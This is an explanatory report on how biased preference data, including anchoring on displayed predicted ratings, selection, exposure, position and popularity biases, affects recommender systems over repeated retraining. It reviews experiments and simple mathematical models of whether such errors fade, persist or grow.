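# How biased preference data affects recommender systems over time

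## How recommender systems come to learn from biased preferences

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a particular user is likely to want from a catalogue too large to look through. Amazon uses one for products, Netflix for films and series, and Spotify for songs. The system learns what people like from the stars they give, the links they click and the songs they play, but much of this behaviour follows earlier recommendations. A viewer rates a film because the service put it on the home screen, and perhaps rates it a little higher because the service had predicted four stars. The recorded preferences can then differ systematically from those users would have reported or shown without that influence, a gap called a *preference bias*. As the system repeatedly retrains on this data, the bias may fade, persist or grow, which can change what the system recommends.

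### Predicting one person's taste from other people's

Most recommender systems rely at least partly on *collaborative filtering*, which means predicting a user's preferences from the recorded preferences of many users. Nobody has to describe the films. Take this invented fragment of a much larger table, with ratings from one to five stars:

| | *Titanic* | *Braveheart* | *Saving Private Ryan* | *Dumb and Dumber* |
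|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | ? | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 4 | |

Joe has not rated *Titanic*. Ana and Chloe rated the other films much as he did, and Ben rated them almost the opposite way. The oldest kind of collaborative filtering predicts a user's rating by averaging those of "neighbours", the users with similar tastes. Ana gave *Titanic* two stars and Chloe three, so the prediction for Joe is 2.5.

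Matrix factorization reaches a prediction by another route. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the method, which supplied most of the models in their winning entries for the Netflix Prize, a public contest in rating prediction. The formula has four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + user offset + item offset + (user factors · item factors)

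The first three parts need no knowledge of individual taste. In the example that Koren and his co-authors give, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe is a critical viewer who tends to give 0.3 less. That makes 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. (They call the offsets "biases", in the sense of a constant added to a formula. These have nothing to do with preference bias.)

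The fourth part measures how well the film suits the user's tastes. Each film gets a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, that measure how strongly it has certain traits, and each user gets a matching list that measures how much they like those traits. The system multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. To extend the example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two traits, romance and battle scenes. Joe's numbers are −1.0 and 0.8, and those of *Titanic* are 1.6 and 0.25. The result is −1.6 + 0.2 = −1.4, which lowers the prediction from 3.9 to 2.5. A real system doesn't label the traits. It derives the numbers from rating patterns alone, and some of the traits make no sense to people.

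Training adjusts the offsets and factors to minimise the squared differences between predicted and recorded ratings, with a penalty on large values to keep the model from memorising the table. These differences are summed over the filled cells only, so any bias in how those cells were filled affects the factors and, through them, the predictions for the empty cells.

Large platforms have moved on from plain matrix factorization. The standard design is now the "two-tower" model, according to De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. One neural network turns what the platform knows about a user into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each item, and the system compares the two lists, usually with the same multiply-and-add step as matrix factorization. They argue that the older method remains a good way to reason about the newer ones, since both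 place users and items in a shared space shaped by the interaction data. If so, research on bias over time may still apply to current systems, even though much of it uses the older algorithms.

### Ratings and traces of behaviour

Star ratings and thumbs up or down are *explicit feedback*, in which users state what they think. Clicks, plays, purchases and viewing time are *implicit feedback*, from which the system has to infer preference. Most platforms learn mainly from implicit feedback because it accumulates without users having to rate anything.

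Implicit feedback, such as viewing records, is also harder to interpret than ratings. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a television recommender from viewing records alone. A viewer who skipped a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, and a purchase may be a gift. A higher viewing count gives more confidence that some preference exists, but it does not necessarily mean a stronger preference, because someone may watch a merely pleasant series every week and a favourite film only once.

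"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" describes a model that splits each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the user has watched any of a show and 0 otherwise. The confidence is 1 + 40 × (number of times watched), where 40 is a setting that worked well in the paper's tests. A show watched twice in full therefore has a weight of 81, while a show the user never watched has a weight of 1, so the model treats not watching as a very weak sign of dislike.

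The two kinds of feedback also differ in timing. People click and buy before they have experienced the item, so a purchase can be poor evidence of satisfaction. On Amazon, for example, many confirmed buyers leave one-star reviews. People usually rate an item after experiencing it, which ought to make ratings better evidence.

### Once round the loop

Suppose Joe opens the service. The system has predicted how much he would like each film he hasn't seen, and it displays the highest-scoring ones, sometimes with their predicted ratings. He chooses one, watches it and rates it, which fills an empty cell in the table. The system then retrains on the updated table, and its predictions change slightly for Joe and for people with similar tastes.

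This cycle is the *feedback loop*. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey that draws on more than 180 papers, divides it into collecting data from users, fitting a model to the data, and serving the results back to users. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) divides it at the moment of consumption, which is more useful for studying bias. Before Joe watches the film, the recommendation is meant to influence him, since one that changed nobody's choice would be useless. After he watches it, any influence on his rating is unwelcome, because designers treat that rating as "ground truth", a measure of real preference that they use to check old predictions and train the system to make new ones.

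### What ground truth would have to be

Adomavicius and colleagues name two conditions that such data should meet. *Representativeness* means that the recorded user-item pairs, which are the filled cells of the table, are a random or at least unbiased sample of all possible pairs. Teenagers' ratings of horror films would not be a representative sample for a general film service. *Independence* means that the rating in each cell depends on the user's judgement of the item and not on the prediction the system displayed.

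Even without a recommender, the ratings on record are not a random sample of all the ratings users could give. People watch trailers, read critics and listen to friends, then choose films they expect to enjoy. This is called *selection bias*. Benjamin Marlin and co-workers demonstrated it with a survey at Yahoo that asked users to rate randomly chosen items, then compared those ratings with ratings of items users had picked for themselves. According to Chen and colleagues, the results showed that people tend to rate what they like and are more likely to rate things they find especially good or especially bad.

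The damage is easy to underestimate because the usual accuracy figures do not show it. Suppose Joe would give five stars to 20 films in a catalogue of 100 and two stars to the other 80, but has rated only ten films, all from those 20. A model that predicts five stars for every film makes no error on the recorded ratings but is wrong by an average of 2.4 stars over the whole catalogue. More ratings of the same kind would not help, since the model would only fit the unrepresentative sample more closely. Several correction methods start from the *propensity*, the probability that a given user's preference for a given item is recorded.

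A recommender adds its own distortions. *Exposure bias* arises because users can respond only to items they have come across, which the previous version of the system largely determines. A missing click may therefore mean that a user didn't know about an item, rather than that they disliked it. *Position bias* is the tendency to pick items near the top of a list regardless of their quality. In eye-tracking studies, people examine the first few entries and rarely look further down.

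*Popularity bias* is the tendency of a system to recommend popular items more than users' own tastes justify. In nearly every catalogue, a few items attract most of the interactions, and a model trained on this data tends to score those items too high and treat obscure ones as disliked. Chen and colleagues reproduce measurements by Himan Abdollahpouri and co-workers in which two common algorithms drew most of their recommendations from the small set of best-known items that accounts for about a fifth of all ratings. Chen and colleagues correctly class this as a bias in the system's output, but it also becomes a bias in the data one round later, after users have chosen from the recommended items.

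Designers tend to take the second condition, independence, for granted. *Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgement to move towards a number seen beforehand. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people first asked whether the share was more or less than 10%, and 45% among those first asked about 65%. A predicted star rating can act as an anchor too. Adomavicius and colleagues call it *preference pollution* when a recommendation seen before consumption shifts the rating given afterwards. In experiments, displaying a prediction one star higher raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars.

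Polluted ratings also make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose Joe would honestly give a film three stars, but the system has shown him a predicted rating of four. If his rating moves toward the prediction by the same 0.35 stars, he reports 3.35. The recorded error is then 0.65 stars, although the true error is a full star, and the next model trains on the 3.35.

*Conformity bias* is a similar pull towards other people's opinions. A user who disliked a film may soften a harsh rating after seeing how highly everyone else rates it. The literature does not consistently distinguish conformity from anchoring. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, classify the shift towards a displayed rating as conformity, and use anchoring for the excessive weight people give to whatever they see first, such as an expensive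 product at the top of a list. In this report, anchoring means movement towards any number seen beforehand, and conformity means movement towards what other people think. An average star rating can plausibly cause both at once.

Position bias can also fall under more than one condition. It mainly affects what people notice, but Chen and colleagues point out that users who trust the system may also overrate the items it places first, in which case position affects their judgement too.

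Their survey lists seven biases: selection, exposure, position, popularity, conformity, unfairness towards groups of people, and *inductive bias*. The last means the assumptions that designers build into a model because it cannot generalise without them, such as the multiply-and-add step in matrix factorization. The survey does not list anchoring on the system's own prediction separately, which is consistent with the complaint of Adomavicius and colleagues that researchers have studied failures of representativeness extensively but failures of independence rather little. The difference matters partly because preference pollution, as they define it, concerns preferences that users *state*. A platform that learns only from clicks and plays avoids it in that strict form but is still fully subject to selection, exposure and position effects.

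### What the studies measure

*Prediction error* is the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings. Some studies average the absolute gaps, while others square them first so that large errors count for more. Many services never show a predicted rating, so the order of the list matters more for them. The usual measure of ranking accuracy is *NDCG* (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It divides each item's relevance by the base-2 logarithm of its position plus one, adds up the results, and divides the total by the score of the best possible order. If only the first and third items in a list of three are relevant, the list scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92.

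*Consumption relevance* is how well the items people consume match their true preferences. It is probably the outcome users care about most, but nobody can observe it directly on a live platform because users' true preferences are unknown. In a simulation, the researcher sets those preferences and can therefore measure relevance. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2023) uses simulation to track relevance alongside prediction accuracy and diversity.

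Diversity can refer to two things, and one can rise while the other falls. *Individual diversity* is how varied one user's consumption is. *Collective diversity* is how evenly all users' combined consumption is spread over the catalogue. If a thousand listeners, each devoted to a different obscure band, all add the same five hits to their playlists, each person's listening becomes more varied, but their combined listening becomes more concentrated.

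Both kinds of study often use the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of concentration that economists also apply to incomes. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, write it as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2 d² w̄)

where wᵢ is the number of times item i was consumed, d is the number of items and w̄ is the average consumption per item. Four films with 7, 1, 1 and 1 viewings give 36 / 80 = 0.45. Equal viewings give 0, and in a large catalogue where one item takes everything the value comes close to 1. A *higher* Gini therefore means *less* diversity.

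Barlacchi and colleagues apply the formula to the whole catalogue for collective diversity, but only to the items a user has consumed at least once for individual diversity. Someone who plays two songs equally often therefore gets the same individual score, 0, as someone who plays two hundred songs equally often. The individual score measures how evenly people spread their attention over what they already know, and is a poor measure of how much they explore.

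### Why a single measurement is not enough

The standard academic test hides part of a fixed set of recorded preferences, trains a model on the rest and scores its predictions for the hidden part. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but the hidden ratings came from the same feedback loop as the visible ones and share their biases, and the model's recommendations during the test don't affect what anyone watches next. *Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation* (Adomavicius, Jannach and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection and extends it to studies with human participants, who typically use a system briefly and often only once. Field experiments on live platforms can run longer, but academics seldom have access to them, and experimenters cannot easily control how users choose.

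Evaluation practice has changed little since then. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) still describes most evaluation as "myopic", including evaluation of methods meant to reduce bias.

Even a small effect can matter if each round builds on the last. An item near the top of a list draws extra clicks, the clicks raise its score, and the higher score keeps it near the top. Chen and colleagues conclude that this loop intensifies biases, though the support they cite for popularity bias comes from simulations. In 2022, Adomavicius and colleagues left open whether the errors from preference pollution accumulate or the system corrects itself. Accuracy may also decline for reasons unrelated to false ratings. In the simulations reported in *Consumption and Performance* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020), users' reliance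 on recommendations generally made the system less useful in the long run, which the paper calls the "performance paradox".

Measuring diversity at a single point in time can suggest the wrong trend. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of shopping and music listening with monthly retraining, and varied the *adoption rate*, the probability that a user picks from the recommendations rather than independently. Individual diversity fell month by month at every adoption rate. At the end, it was still mostly higher where adoption was higher, clearly so for music and only mildly for shopping, because heavy users of recommendations had started with more varied choices. The final figures alone could therefore suggest that recommendations were broadening people's tastes.

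Diversity also fell in the runs where simulated users ignored the recommendations, so the decline alone does not show that the recommender caused it. Attributing a trend to the recommendations requires measurements over time and a comparison with what would have happened without them.

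## Experiments on how a displayed rating changes the rating people give

Randomized experiments can test whether seeing a predicted rating for an item changes the rating someone then gives it, which is one step of the feedback loop. A live platform's records can't isolate this effect, because if people who saw a prediction of four stars give about four stars, the number may have swayed them or the system may have predicted well. An experimenter can show randomly chosen people a number that is wrong by a known amount and check whether their ratings shift toward it.

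### Rating films from memory

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing*, ran early experiments of this kind on MovieLens, a film recommendation site built by researchers at the University of Minnesota. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes one in which users re-rated films they had already rated. Users who saw no predicted rating mostly repeated their old ratings. Others saw a "prediction" that was really their own old rating raised or lowered by one point, and their new ratings tended to shift in the same direction.

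Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release on the work, adds that the false number could turn a negative rating into a positive one, or the reverse. In a separate experiment, users rated films they had never rated on the site. A control group saw the system's real predictions, while the others saw predictions skewed up or down. Users' ratings shifted towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was skewed.

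Users expressed dissatisfaction when the predictions were inaccurate. Joseph Konstan, who led the group with John Riedl, concluded that a system that deliberately shows false predictions gains some influence in the short term but loses users' trust in the long term. This loss of trust might limit how far a very inaccurate system can shift its users' ratings, though it offers less protection against errors too small to notice.

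People in these experiments rated films they had seen some time before, which weakened the design. Someone who can't remember exactly how much they liked a film may reasonably treat a displayed rating as a reminder. The experiments therefore left open whether a displayed rating can change the rating people give when the experience is fresh.

### Rating television straight after watching it

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and their co-authors studied how a displayed rating affects the rating people give in three laboratory studies. They first reported the studies in 2011 and published them in a journal in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences*. The participants came from a paid pool and received a fixed fee.

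In the simplest study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom that none of them had seen and rated it from one to five stars in half-star steps. Before watching, some read that a recommender system predicted they would give the show 1.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 4.5. No algorithm had produced either number. The average rating was 2.78 stars among people who saw 1.5, 3.48 among those who saw 4.5, and 3.22 in a control group that saw no number. The 0.70-star gap between the first two groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for the effect of a single sentence on a screen.

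The researchers also tried two variations. Some participants saw the number only after the episode, just before rating it, and gave 2.88 or 3.43 stars. Others saw it before the episode, along with a warning that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative. They gave 2.83 or 3.08, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The next study used a real recommender instead of arbitrary numbers. Another 197 people rated the television shows they knew, and a collaborative filtering algorithm predicted their ratings for the rest. Each person then watched an episode of an unfamiliar show with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers displayed either the unchanged prediction, the prediction raised by 1.5 stars, the prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction.

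Since people watched different shows, their raw ratings were not comparable. The researchers instead measured the *rating drift*:

rating drift = user's rating − system's unaltered prediction

If the system predicts that Joe will give a show 3.0 stars but displays 4.5, and Joe gives it 3.5, his drift is +0.5, the difference between his rating and the system's actual prediction. We can't tell much from one person's drift, because the prediction may have been wrong anyway. But with random assignment, these prediction errors should be about the same on average in every group, so a difference in average drift between groups measures the effect of the displayed number.

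The average drift in ratings was +0.40 for people who saw a raised prediction and −0.12 for those who saw a lowered one. It was +0.13 for people who saw the unaltered prediction and +0.14 for those who saw none, so showing the unaltered prediction barely changed the average rating.

### Where the figure of 0.35 stars comes from

The third study measured how the effect varies with the size of the error in the displayed rating. It used jokes because one person can read and rate dozens of them in a session. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes to provide data for the algorithm's predictions, then rated 40 more with a predicted rating beside each. Ten of these predictions were genuine. The other 30 were raised or lowered by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 stars, with five jokes for each size and direction.

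The average drift rose from −0.53 for predictions lowered by 1.5 stars to +0.53 for those raised by 1.5. A straight line with a slope of 0.35 fits the points well, meaning that each star added to the displayed prediction raised the rating people gave by about 0.35 stars. The researchers found no sign that the effect levelled off for larger alterations, and no significant difference between upward and downward ones. The correlation between the alteration and the drift averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, so some followed the displayed predictions closely and a few not at all.

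In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues give 0.35 as the general size of the effect on a five-star scale. The television results were smaller. In each comparison below, the high number was three stars above the low one:

| What people rated | How they saw the number | Gap between high and low groups | Gap per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comedy episode | Before watching | 0.70 | 0.23 |
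| One comedy episode | After watching | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| One comedy episode | Before watching, with the warning | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Episodes of various shows | Before watching, altered real prediction | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | Beside each joke, altered real prediction | 1.06 | 0.35 |

Displayed ratings had roughly half to two-thirds as strong an effect for television as for jokes, excluding the group that saw the warning. The reason can't be determined from these studies. People may have weaker opinions about a joke than about an episode, or people who rate 40 items in a row may rely on the displayed ratings to save effort. In either case, applying 0.35 to a film or television service may overstate the bias.

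The figure of 0.35 also does not show that people move 35% of the way from their own opinion to whatever number they see. If they did, a genuine prediction would pull ratings toward it from both sides and shrink the spread of the drift by about a third. In the joke study, the standard deviation of the drift was 1.07 with no prediction and 0.97 with a genuine one, a fall of less than a tenth. In the study of various shows, it did not fall (0.94 and 0.96). This is only a rough check, because some of the spread is ordinary inconsistency in how people rate, which would not shrink. Still, it gives little sign that genuine predictions inflate a system's measured accuracy as much as the 35% rule implies.

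The two television studies seem to conflict on whether a low or a high displayed rating has more effect. In one, the low number shifted ratings of the single comedy episode more than the high number did. In the other, 102 people happened to watch the same comedy, and only the raised prediction clearly affected their ratings. The researchers suggest that the asymmetry depends on the show, but with groups of 22 to 31 people, chance is at least as good an explanation.

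### Prices, average ratings and lists without numbers

The ratings in these studies had no consequences for participants, who may therefore have had no reason to think hard about them. Later experiments by the same team, which Adomavicius and colleagues summarise in their review, used money instead of ratings. Participants saw digital songs with predicted star ratings, some of which the researchers had randomly raised or lowered, and could buy each song by naming a price between 0 and 99 cents. One extra star raised the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%. The effect persisted when participants had to listen to a sample first, so they were not just using the stars to guess what an unknown song sounded like.

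Many websites display the average of other customers' ratings instead of a personalised prediction of how the reader will rate the item. In a further experiment with jokes, both kinds of displayed rating shifted the ratings people gave by similar amounts. Displaying them together had about the same effect as displaying either alone, though the personalised rating then seemed to have more influence.

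Most recommendations today appear in a row or ranked list without any number. Researchers call these *top-N lists* because they show the N items that the system scores highest for a user. A list of the system's worst suggestions would not be believable, so the team instead compared lists labelled as top recommendations with unlabelled lists, and displayed predicted ratings beside the items in only some of them. Lists with ratings produced the usual bias, but those without ratings produced no detectable bias in the ratings people gave afterwards, whether the lists were personalised or based on average ratings.

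This finding suggests that a service that displays neither predictions nor averages may collect ratings that are fairly free of preference pollution, though it is still subject to exposure bias and position bias. The experiment also doesn't cover every modern format. Adomavicius and colleagues single out Netflix's switch to a "percent match" for predictions and thumbs up or down for ratings as a combination that still needed testing.

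### Why a number shifts the answer

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for anchoring, and these experiments rule out some of them as complete explanations.

*Uncertain memory* is the most natural explanation for the MovieLens results. A person who is unsure how much they liked a film starts from the displayed number and stops at the first rating that seems plausible, so a lower starting number leads to a lower rating. A related explanation is *biased recall*, in which seeing a high number makes a person remember the good scenes. Both should matter much less for a joke or an episode that has just ended, but the shift appeared there too. Uncertainty therefore can't fully explain the shift, even if it adds to the effect for films seen long ago.

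Adomavicius and colleagues use *priming* to mean that a rating seen in advance changes the experience itself. For example, a viewer who expects a four-star film enjoys it more. If priming were the main cause, a rating displayed only after the episode should have had little effect. The gap was 0.70 stars when people saw the rating before watching and 0.55 when they saw it after, a difference well within chance. The researchers conclude that the shift happens while a person is deciding on an answer. The result shows that the shift can happen without priming, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a priming effect of a few tenths of a star.

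If a high prediction made Joe enjoy the film more, his higher rating would accurately report an experience that the system had changed, but if it only changed his answer, the rating overstates how much he enjoyed the film. The timing result favours the second explanation. The song experiments complicate it a little, because people who name a higher price are acting on the shifted judgement as well as reporting it. Both cases count as preference bias, because the user would have given a different rating without the displayed prediction.

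The role of trust in the system is harder to assess. In other settings, plainly irrelevant numbers can act as anchors. Adomavicius, in *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, describes an experiment in which people thought of the last two digits of their social security number before bidding on products, and those with higher numbers bid 60 to 120% more. If recommendations worked the same way, a warning about the system's reliability should not change their effect. The journal version of the television and joke studies concludes that it does, and that the effect is therefore not purely numerical.

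The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 2011 paper reports a significant gap without the warning and a non-significant gap with it, but it doesn't test whether the two gaps differ. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 0.45 stars between the gaps, with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could account for it. Trust probably plays some part, since it would be odd if people gave equal weight to advice they had reason to doubt. But the top-N result suggests that trust without a number is not enough. A list labelled as the system's best picks also endorses each item, and it left ratings unchanged.

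*Scale compatibility* is the idea that an anchor has a stronger effect when it uses the same units as the answer, as when people see a star rating and then give one. The song experiments show that matching units are not required, since star ratings affected the prices people gave in cents. Matching does seem to strengthen the effect, though. When the team later compared rating displays, the bias was larger when the display and the answer had the same format.

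No single mechanism explains all the results, and several may operate at once. Showing people personalised ratings had much the same effect as showing them average ratings, so it is hard to separate anchoring on a number from conformity with other people.

### One vote on a busy website

All of these experiments stop once a person has given a rating or named a price. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, followed what happened next on a news website where readers vote comments up or down and can see the resulting score. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an artificial up-vote or down-vote and left the others alone. The scores came from other readers rather than a recommender, so the experiment mainly tests conformity, but it has the advantage of observing real users who had not come to take part in a study.

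A fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up. The effect accumulated, and the final scores of these comments were 25% higher on average than those of untouched ones. A fake down-vote on the same site drew some further down-votes, but it also prompted other readers to correct it with up-votes, which outweighed the down-votes, so the error faded.

An extra vote might raise a score by attracting different types of voter. In his blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Sean Taylor explains that the team checked this by observing the same users many times, on comments with and without artificial votes. The artificial votes attracted more voters, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted different types. They also found that groups of users cast a larger share of up-votes than they otherwise would, so at least part of the effect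 was a change of opinion.

Readers on the website corrected negative votes, but in the joke study low displayed ratings shifted people's ratings about as strongly as high ones. One possible reason is that a website vote is public and affects how a comment fares, so readers who think a comment has been treated unfairly can do something about it, a motive that laboratory participants lack. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that another possibility was that this particular site was generally positive. The herding also depended on the subject, appearing for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or "fun". The published account contains no good explanation for that pattern. Because the effect varied by subject, the 25% figure may not apply to films or songs.

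### The same songs in eight worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) went further by running a complete feedback loop several times with real people. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them and could download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

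The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and people saw only the counts from their own world. This produced eight separate histories of the same market. A real platform has only one history, so nobody can tell whether its biggest hit would become a hit again if the market started over.

The researchers used the group without counts to measure each song's appeal. Visible counts made success more unequal, and the Gini coefficient of downloads was higher in all eight worlds than in this group. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a randomly ordered grid and then in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded. Inequality was greater with the column.

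Success also became less predictable. To measure this, the researchers compared each song's share of all downloads in every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 10% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair was eight percentage points. The differences between worlds were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, and larger still when songs were listed in a ranked column. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song of middling appeal could end up almost anywhere.

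A feedback loop can therefore turn small accidents among early users into lasting differences, even when nobody manipulates anything and the users are alike on average. But the published results concern downloads, so they show that visible popularity changes what people choose. They don't show whether it also changes how much people say they like it. Popular songs in the ranked column had both a high count and the best position on the page, while the independent group saw its column in random order, so position bias may explain some of the increase. The site also had no recommender that learned individual tastes and only sorted songs by popularity.

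Salganik and his co-authors suspected that they had underestimated social influence, because each person took part only once and could not discuss the songs with others. The experiment also lacked the advertising, reviews and media attention found in real markets.

### How long the shift lasts

Most of the evidence on displayed predictions comes from single sessions with little at stake. Even in the song experiments, participants could offer at most 99 cents. The evidence also comes from few researchers. The MovieLens group worked at the University of Minnesota, as did three of the four researchers behind the television and joke studies when they first reported them in 2011. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of how well MovieLens users forecast their own ratings, still relies on the 2003 and 2013 papers for the claim that a displayed prediction pulls ratings towards itself.

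That paper also notes that the same person often rates the same item differently on different occasions. For a system that learns from many users, this is a smaller problem than anchoring, because random inconsistency tends to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Anchoring pulls ratings towards the rating the system displays, so it shifts them in the same direction each time the system makes the same error.

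*Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment* (Wang, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports experiments that displayed no rating and instead varied whether customers gave a star rating before or after writing their review. Those who rated first gave higher ratings to good service and lower ratings to bad service, and the effect was stronger for things people buy for pleasure than for practical products. Wang, Wang and Liu see the same pattern in records from Yelp, which asks for the rating first and has many extreme scores, and Letterboxd, which asks for the review first and has fewer. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments, since Yelp users review restaurants and other businesses while Letterboxd users review films. The experiments fit the idea that people partly make up a rating on the spot, which would leave it open to influence from whatever is on the screen.

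Little of this research measures how long the influence of a displayed number lasts. The comedy study shows that it can last at least 20 minutes, the minimum time participants had to watch between seeing the number and giving their rating. In 2022, Adomavicius and colleagues listed delays of a day, a week and a month among the topics that still needed study.

How long a displayed rating influences people hardly matters to the system when they rate on the spot. Once an inflated rating is recorded, the next model trains on it, even if the user has forgotten the prediction by the evening. The duration matters more to a service that could choose when to ask for ratings. If the effect wears off within a day, a request sent the following week might collect less biased ratings. By then, however, people would be rating from memory, and the MovieLens results suggest that they would follow the number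 again if the service displayed it beside the request.

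## Mathematical models of when a bias fades, persists or grows

A displayed prediction can shift someone's rating by a fraction of a star, but the experiments don't show whether such errors accumulate once the system trains on them. Mathematical models can't establish this for a real platform, but they can show which assumptions make the errors fade, persist or grow. For anchoring, this takes only a short calculation.

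### Anchoring on its own

The following example is an illustration, not a published model. A system predicts a film's rating as the mean of its ratings so far and shows that prediction to every new viewer. Without it, each viewer would report the film's true value. The prediction pulls their rating a fraction *a* of the way towards itself, so if it is one star too high and *a* is 0.35, the next rating is 0.35 stars too high. If e(n) is the error in the prediction after n ratings, then

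e(n+1) = e(n) × (n + a) / (n + 1)

because the n old ratings are off by e(n) on average and the new one is off by a × e(n). Suppose the first rating is one star too high and the later ones contain no other noise:

| Ratings so far | Error without anchoring (a = 0) | Error with anchoring (a = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

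The error shrinks in both columns, but much more slowly with anchoring. It takes about 41 ratings instead of 10 to fall to 0.10 stars, and about 1,400 instead of 100 to fall to 0.01. The error would persist forever only if *a* were exactly 1, and would grow only if *a* were above 1, meaning that viewers overshoot the prediction. The joke experiment's estimate of 0.35 is well below 1, so anchoring alone delays the correction of an error but doesn't amplify it.

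The delay also depends on what the system does with old data. If it averaged only the newest batch of ratings at each retraining, the error would fall to 35% of its previous size every round, and to about 0.04 stars after three rounds.

### Errors that nobody corrects

The example assumes that people keep watching the film whatever its prediction. In a second example, two films are both worth three stars, but the first viewer gives one of them four stars and the other two. From then on, people watch only films with a prediction of at least three. After ten ratings, the overrated film's prediction is 0.25 stars too high. Nobody watches the underrated film, so its prediction stays one star too low. The average error has gone from zero to −0.375. Anchoring didn't cause this imbalance, because without it the overrated film's prediction would have fallen faster and the average would be −0.45.

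Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. They proposed that it explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

Ratings can stay biased even when people only partly avoid items that start badly. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example that can be restated in terms of films. Two people rate a new film. If their average is above its true value, ten more people watch and rate it, and if it is below, only one more does. When the first average is one star too high, the ten later ratings reduce the expected error to 1/6 of a star. When it is one star too low, the single later rating reduces the expected error only to 2/3 of a star. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one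 star, the final average is 0.141 stars too low across all possible first averages, and about 59% of films end up underrated. The bias is proportional to that standard deviation, so it is larger for films that divide opinion. Denrell proves that the bias is downward for any distribution of ratings, provided a higher early average always leads to a larger later sample.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for a system that repeatedly chooses among several items. The proof requires that a better record never makes an item less likely to be picked, and that the record of an item that isn't picked doesn't affect the choice among the others. Under these conditions, the expected average of every item, including the best, is too low or at best correct. In the paper's smallest example, the system shows each of two items to one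 user, then shows whichever did better to a third user. If half of all users would like each item, the expected share of likes on record is 43.75% for both.

*Exploration*, which means sometimes recommending items that don't currently look best, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Several standard exploring algorithms meet both conditions, so the theorem applies to them. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, an algorithm that favours little-tested options soon estimated the best option with almost no bias. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the current leader, did not, because it sometimes abandoned the best option after an unlucky start. Both algorithms could leave weaker options underrated. A bad early rating matters most for an item that might otherwise have been picked again, and little for one so far behind its competitors that the system would have ignored it anyway.

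Rarely rated items are affected most, partly because a mean of three ratings is usually less accurate than a mean of three hundred, and partly because an item that starts with a low average gets few new ratings that could correct it. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* reports this pattern in more than 80 million online ratings. Items with high averages attracted more new ratings than items with low ones, and items with few ratings ranked lower than their quality deserved.

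A system can limit the problem by giving less weight to small samples. Denrell shows that a learner has no bias on average if it starts with accurate beliefs about the catalogue as a whole and revises them only as evidence comes in. The penalty on large values in matrix factorization works similarly. Even then, most estimates end up below the catalogue average, but a minority lie far enough above it to balance them.

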